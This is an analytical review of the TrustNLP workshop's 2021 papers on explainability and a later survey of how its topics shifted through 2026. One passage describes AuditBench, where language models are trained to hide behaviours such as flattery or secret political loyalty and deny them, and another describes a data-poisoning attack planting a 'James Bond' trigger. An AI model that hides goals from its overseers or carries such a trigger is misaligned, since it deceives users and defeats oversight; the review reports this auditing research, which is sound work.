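In *xER*, by Vadrevu, Hwu and colleagues (2021), the calculation itself is supposed to be the explanation. The task is entity resolution, working out which mentions in records or documents refer to the same person or thing. Each mention is a node in a graph, and a separate model scores each pair, with positive scores favouring a match and negative scores counting against one. The program then splits the graph into groups called cliques so that the total score within groups is as high as possible. Every node in a clique is linked to every other, so if A matches B and B matches C, A must also match C.

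The paper gives real scores for four mentions, numbered 7, 12, 20 and 25:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | 0.456 |
| 7 and 20 | 0.999 |
| 12 and 20 | 0.085 |
| 7 and 25 | −0.076 |
| 12 and 25 | −0.156 |
| 20 and 25 | −0.253 |

Grouping mentions 7, 12 and 20 together scores 0.456 + 0.999 + 0.085 = 1.540. Adding 25 would change the total by −0.485 (the paper's text gives −3.0, which is inconsistent with its table), leaving 1.055. Grouping only 7 and 20 scores 0.999. The best of the 15 possible groupings puts 7, 12 and 20 together and leaves 25 alone, which is also the correct answer. Mention 12 has little in common with 20 and is in the group mainly because it resembles 7. It would drop out if its score with 20 fell below −0.456.

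Finding the best grouping quickly gets harder as graphs grow. Vadrevu and colleagues first list the maximal cliques (cliques that are not part of a larger one), then have an optimiser choose among them and split them where necessary. This needs far fewer inputs than listing every clique, but it can still be slow. On one graph of 49 mentions, keeping more of the weak links raised the running time from 0.3 seconds to over two and a half hours without improving F1.

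On three standard datasets, xER had F1 scores of 92.0, 95.1 and 95.7. An earlier optimisation method scored 94.8, 95.1 and 94.4, so neither was clearly better. The researchers also report 91–97% on news text, but for that test they generated the pair scores by adding random noise to the correct answers. The results show that the optimiser copes with noise, but they are weak evidence of how it would do with scores from a real model.

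An optimal partition is explainable in a limited sense. Given the scores, anyone can check why one grouping beats another, and the explanation is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the answer. But it doesn't explain the scores. In the 49-mention graph, xER wrongly linked four pairs because noise had made their scores positive, and the optimiser could not detect the errors. The explanation also gets harder to follow as the graph grows, since where one mention goes can depend on many others. The researchers left tests with people to future work.

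### Predicting where a classifier goes wrong

In *Accountable Error Characterization*, Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021) of IBM explained a model's mistakes instead of its decisions. They trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and ran it on 11,664 tweets about airlines, where it was right 60% of the time. That is a weak model to start from, since always answering "negative" would have been right 63% of the time.

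They then trained a second classifier, AEC, to predict which tweets the first one had got wrong. Its inputs are features people can understand, such as counts of emotion words, questions, thanks, times and dates, and types of grammatical link. The explanation is a ranking of the features that best predict errors. AEC correctly flagged, for example, a complaint about 90 minutes on hold that the sentiment classifier had labelled neutral. AEC finds features that go along with errors but does not examine the inside of the sentiment model, so a developer can only guess at the causes. The high rank of times might suggest that the classifier, trained on film reviews, hasn't learned to treat long waits as negative. The published ranking also doesn't show whether a feature makes an error more or less likely.

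The test compared AEC with uncertainty sampling, which picks the texts on which the sentiment classifier is least confident. The counts of real errors below are calculated from the precision reported in the paper. The test set was balanced, so random picks would find real errors about half the time.

| Tweets picked | Errors found by uncertainty sampling | Errors found by AEC | Expected by chance |
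|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| 30 | 23 | 25 | 15 |
| 40 | 30 | 33 | 20 |
| 50 | 37 | 38 | 25 |

Both methods clearly beat chance, but AEC's lead is never more than three tweets. Among the last ten picks, AEC found five errors, no better than chance, while uncertainty sampling found seven. Misra and colleagues concluded that AEC had outperformed uncertainty sampling, but these numbers are too small to support that.

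The comparison also gives AEC an advantage, because AEC learned from 7,448 labelled tweets and uncertainty sampling needs no labels. A developer with that many labelled tweets could retrain the sentiment classifier on them. The obvious next experiment was to test whether the tweets AEC picks improve the classifier more than other tweets do, and the researchers described this as work in progress.

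### A proposal to test explanations on planted bugs

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, asked whether an explanation helps someone do a task. It is a vision paper with one small illustration and no user study. They focused on developers looking for models that are right for the wrong reasons. Such bugs are hard to find from accuracy scores because the model does well on any test data that contains the same misleading pattern.

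To know whether an explanation has revealed a bug, a researcher needs a model with a known bug. The usual way to get one is to plant a decoy, a false clue in the training data that goes along with a particular label. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had done this with images, placing all birds against sky and all dogs against bamboo. Idahl and colleagues wanted a shared collection of such datasets and models for text, and set out what it would need:

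- **The model has to learn the decoy.** The false clue should be simpler or more reliable than the real ones, and common enough to matter. Researchers should check that a model trained on the altered data does much worse on the original data.
- **The decoy should look natural.** If people can spot it by reading the data, they don't need an explanation. An earlier study had inserted the words "text" and "video" at random places in film reviews, which left obviously broken sentences.
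- **Researchers should measure its strength.** Applicability is the number of texts that contain the decoy, coverage is that number divided by all texts, and productivity is the largest share of the affected texts that have the same label.
- **The test should measure speed as well as success.** Earlier studies often showed people only examples that contained the bug, which a developer in real life could not do.

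To illustrate why speed matters, they removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a training set. This raised the decoy's productivity to 100% without making any sentence look odd. The resulting model was right on only 47.5% of test reviews containing "movie", about the same as guessing, but fewer than 3.3% of reviews were affected. A developer who read explanations for 20 random reviews would have less than a 50% chance of seeing an affected one, and would need to read about 70 for a 90% chance.

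By this standard, none of the other four papers shows that its explanations are useful, since none had anyone use them. AEC comes closest in purpose because finding errors is a developer's job. MOXIE would be the easiest to test, by planting a bias in a classifier and seeing whether people find it sooner with MOXIE than without. xER could be tested similarly by asking people to find wrongly merged records. The rules in *Interpretability Rules* might help someone correct a bad extraction, but a plausible rule that had nothing to do with the decision could also mislead them about the cause.

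### What later benchmarks found

Researchers have since built several tests of this kind. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an audio decoy made by adding coughs only to speech clips labelled "happy". *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalizes Idahl and colleagues' question by defining an explanation's value for debugging as the model's test accuracy after the developer has repaired it.

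Studies with people have often been small. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science students marked the concepts that an image classifier should not be using. *HiBug2* (2025), which, like AEC, groups a model's errors under readable descriptions, had a user study with four participants. All four preferred it to its predecessor, but this is weak evidence that it helps people fix models.

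The closest match to the 2021 proposal is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which is much larger and replaces the human developer with an AI agent. It contains 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit them. The agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target model to continue.

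Tools that look inside the model did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped. One that pushed the model's internal state towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent didn't use it enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. A benchmark that scored only the explanations would not have revealed this, which supports Idahl and colleagues' case for testing the whole task.

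*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists other discouraging results. In ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark where a language model tries to predict another model's behaviour, no explanation method led to better predictions than giving no explanation. In Pando, from 2026, most methods that look inside a model did no better than prompting it on the same budget. But the paper also cites a 2021 study of a Space Invaders program that couldn't see its own ship. Explanations raised the share of non-experts who identified that flaw from 57% to 90%. So explanations can help people find a planted bug, but it is much less clear that they work better than questioning the model.

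Rachum and colleagues plan to score explanations by how well they help an AI coding agent repair a broken program. The comparison will include agents given no explanation. They had not run the comparison when they published the design in August 2026, and they caution that what helps an AI agent fix a bug may not help a person.

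## How the 2021 topics compare with later editions: a survey of 144 papers

Five of the eight papers in 2021 were about explanation, as were four of the eight in 2022. The number had fallen to two of 38 by 2025, then rose to 13 of 41 in 2026. These counts come from *From Interpretability to Control*, in which Gupta and colleagues sorted all 144 archival papers from the six editions by trust dimension, the aspect of trustworthiness each paper mainly addresses.

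### How the survey sorted the papers

Gupta and colleagues started from the six dimensions of TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark for large language models, and merged safety with machine ethics. This left five dimensions: truthfulness, fairness, robustness, privacy, and ethics and safety. TrustLLM does not test explainability, so they added it as a sixth, partly because it dominated the workshop's first two years. Without it, five of the eight papers from 2021 would have had no category. A paper could belong to several categories or none.

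One author labelled every paper from its title and abstract. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did so too, following the same instructions. All three agreed completely on 87 papers (60%). The author then reviewed the other 57 alongside the models' suggestions and chose the final labels.

The table shows how well each model agreed with the human before that review, as measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

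| Trust dimension | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nova Lite 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Privacy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Robustness | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Explainability | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Truthfulness | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Ethics and safety | 0.53 | 0.51 |

According to the survey, the models also matched the human on 92.2% and 90.5% of individual yes-or-no decisions. These figures overstate the agreement because most papers lack most labels. An annotator who never assigned any label would have matched about 82% of the final decisions.

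Agreement was weakest on truthfulness and on ethics and safety, which also showed the most striking growth. A rise from zero to 13 papers is too large to come from labelling errors, but a difference of one or two papers could. Only one person labelled the papers, so we also don't know how often two people would have agreed. These doubts matter little for 2021, because the final human label and both models' labels match for all eight papers.

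### What changed between 2021 and 2026

| Trust dimension | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Papers in the volume | 8 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 38 | 41 |

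The volume grew fivefold, so shares are more informative than counts. Explainability fell from 63% of the papers in 2021 to 32% in 2026, when it tied for first place. Fairness fell from 25% to 15% over the same period. Gupta and colleagues call it the most stable dimension, which is a reasonable description of the counts since 2023.

A few of the survey's figures are inconsistent, though not enough to change the overall trends. In the abstract, truthfulness accounts for 37% of papers in 2025 and 2026, but in the table it accounts for 27 of 79, or 34% (37% is the figure for 2025 alone). In one passage, the 2026 counts are 11 papers on explainability and eight on ethics and safety, but in the table they are 13 and nine.

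Most explainability papers of 2026 differ in kind from those of 2021. Gupta and colleagues attribute the revival to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Researchers in this area train simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal states, or alter those states and see how the output changes. In 2021, by contrast, Tang and Surdeanu built a decoder that wrote rules to explain a model's decisions, but they did not show that the rules were related to those decisions.

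*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that seemed to distinguish types of reasoning but had actually detected the format of the task. This is the same "right for the wrong reasons" problem that Idahl and colleagues wanted explanations to expose. Some of the 13 papers are still in the older style. Judging by their titles, at least three are not about model internals, including one that compares models' explanations of their own answers with human ones.

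### What the 2021 call asked for and what it got

The 2021 call listed eight topics, and the accepted papers covered about half of them. PrivEmb was about differential privacy, two papers measured bias, and five were about explanation. AEC also fits "accountability", since Misra and colleagues began with customers who want companies to account for their systems' errors. No paper was mainly about ethics, causal inference or data generation.

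Robustness was also missing as a main subject, although the organisers had named it among the qualities they wanted in models. Two papers came close. MOXIE searches for single words that flip a label, much as an attacker would, and Idahl and colleagues' proposal involves misleading patterns, a common reason why models fail on new data.

The largest gap was the conflict between privacy and fairness, which the organisers had given as a reason for holding the workshop. No paper in 2021 addressed it, and the survey's labels suggest that none has since. None of the nine privacy papers in six editions also has a fairness label.

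Authors did study other conflicts. In 2024 Bui and von der Wense studied adapters, small add-on modules that developers train instead of a whole network. Adapters saved training time with little loss of accuracy, but in some settings they made an existing bias worse. Also in 2024, Brandl and colleagues found that improving a model's fairness did not reliably improve its explanations, or vice versa.

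The call for the sixth edition, which ACL posted for a workshop in San Diego on 4 July 2026, has 13 topics. All eight from 2021 are still there in some form, though "Differential Privacy" has become "Privacy-Preserving Model Training" and "Accountability" now shares a line with safety and robustness. Five are new:

- unlearning and model editing (removing or changing what a trained model has learned)
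- culturally aware and inclusive language models
- red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), attacks and defences
- hallucination, meaning fluent but false output, and "unqualified suggestion"
- detecting and reducing toxic language

The organisers also listed the same five qualities for models as in 2021. Causal inference is still on the list, but the survey has no category for it, so its counts can't show whether many such papers ever appeared.

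### Whether topics follow new capabilities

Gupta and colleagues interpret the counts as a response to new AI capabilities. The first two editions had one paper in total on robustness, privacy and truthfulness. The 2023 edition, the first after ChatGPT's release, had six on each. They also link the 2024 work on trade-offs to better and more open models, and the later interest in safety and model internals to AI agents and to systems that handle images and sound. They caution that they found the pattern in hindsight, from four such events.

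With only eight papers, the 2021 volume is too small for us to say much about this. If we treat its papers as random draws from a larger body of work, a topic with no papers among the eight could still have a true share of up to about 37% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Robustness and truthfulness each made up 21% of the 2023 papers. If the true share of robustness had also been 21% in 2021, a volume of eight would still have had no robustness paper about one time in seven. Similarly, five explainability papers out of eight are compatible with a true share anywhere from 24% to 91%, a range that includes the 32% of 2026.

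Adding 2022 strengthens the case for a real change. If the true share were 21%, the chance of finding no robustness papers among the first 16 would be about 2%, and the same applies to truthfulness. Something about the workshop probably changed between 2022 and 2023.

It is less clear that ChatGPT was the cause. The explanation fits truthfulness well, and one of the 2023 papers is called *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*. It fits robustness less well, since one of the 2023 robustness papers defends BERT, a model from 2018, and another adapts English attacks to Chinese. Two of that year's six privacy papers continue the older work on adding noise to word embeddings. The number of privacy papers then fell back to zero in 2024, even though far more people were using chatbots. The workshop also grew from eight papers to 28, and a larger workshop usually covers more subjects anyway.

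The return of explainability is also hard to attribute to a new capability. Gupta and colleagues themselves say that old questions come back when new methods make them tractable, which is a different cause.

### The same topics elsewhere at NAACL 2021

The subjects missing from TrustNLP in 2021 were already well established at its host conference. NAACL's *Area Descriptions* list no area for robustness or privacy, but authors submitted papers on those subjects anyway, under other headings. The titles in NAACL's *Accepted Papers* include:

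- **Robustness:** *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* and *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*
- **Privacy:** *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*
- **Truthfulness:** *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, along with several papers on factual errors in summaries
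- **Safety:** *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*
- **Causal inference:** *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*

Some of this work would still fit in today. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, a paper from the main NAACL 2021 conference, Wallace and colleagues added 50 examples to a sentiment classifier's training data. The classifier then frequently labelled text containing "James Bond" as positive, although none of the 50 examples mentioned him. Kai-Wei Chang, one of TrustNLP's organisers, also had a paper on robustness at the main conference.

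So researchers were studying hallucination and attacks on models well before ChatGPT. What the survey dates to 2023 is their arrival at this workshop.

The separate privacy workshop, PrivateNLP, met on 11 June 2021, the day after TrustNLP. It accepted seven archival papers and one non-archival paper, according to ACL's *PrivateNLP 2021* (2021). TrustNLP had only one privacy paper, which was also archival. Its first author, Oluwaseyi Feyisetan, was one of PrivateNLP's organisers.

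The abstracts in ACL's *Proceedings of the Third Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2021) cover a wider range than TrustNLP's single paper on privacy. Hoory and colleagues trained a version of BERT on clinical notes with differential privacy at ε = 1 and lost only a little accuracy. Xu, Feyisetan and others addressed the problem that the nearest word after a small amount of noise is usually the original one, which Asghar and colleagues took up again in 2026. Xu and colleagues' method chooses between the nearest and second-nearest words.

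Causal inference got its own workshop later in 2021. ACL's *Final call for Papers* lists the first edition for 10 November at another conference and includes causal explanations of models among the workshop's topics.

Gupta and colleagues compared TrustNLP with the wider field, using 2,169 papers from four major conferences between 2021 and 2026. They chose papers with a trust-related keyword in the title and had Claude Sonnet 5 label them. They found that TrustNLP's mix of topics closely followed the average. But the comparison they show pools all six years, and the eight papers from 2021 are only 6% of TrustNLP's total, so we can infer almost nothing about 2021 from it. The keyword filter may also have missed relevant work. The title of the clinical-notes paper above has none of the keywords that the survey gives as examples.

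Figures in NAACL's *Paper Review Process* allow a rough comparison with the main conference for 2021 alone. The conference accepted 28 papers on interpretability and 10 on ethics, bias and fairness, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. TrustNLP's ratio of explanation papers to fairness papers was 2.5 to 1. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because NAACL's interpretability area was broader and included studies of what models learn about grammar. Still, TrustNLP's emphasis on explanation over fairness seems to have been normal for its time.

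### Where the survey departs from the 2021 record

Twelve of the survey's 13 authors have helped organise at least one edition of the workshop, so they have an interest in presenting it as representative of the field. This matters little for the counts, which anyone can check against the published labels for every paper, but their account of the early years calls for more caution.

The survey describes the 2021 and 2022 keynotes through two speakers, Wang and Yang, but both appear in ACL's *TrustNLP 2022* (2022) and neither was on the 2021 programme. It also states that early work established interpretability as a way to audit decisions in areas such as healthcare and law, but the main experiments in the five explanation papers of 2021 used other material, such as film reviews, news and tweets about airlines.

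A more important discrepancy concerns uncertainty. Under the heading of error characterisation, Gupta and colleagues write that early researchers wanted models to "quantify their own uncertainty", and that this anticipated the 2025 work on truthfulness and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). But in AEC, the 2021 paper on error characterisation, Misra and colleagues treated the sentiment model's own uncertainty as the method to beat. The survey's labels also weaken this claim, since its definition of truthfulness includes uncertainty estimation but it has no truthfulness papers for 2021 or 2022.
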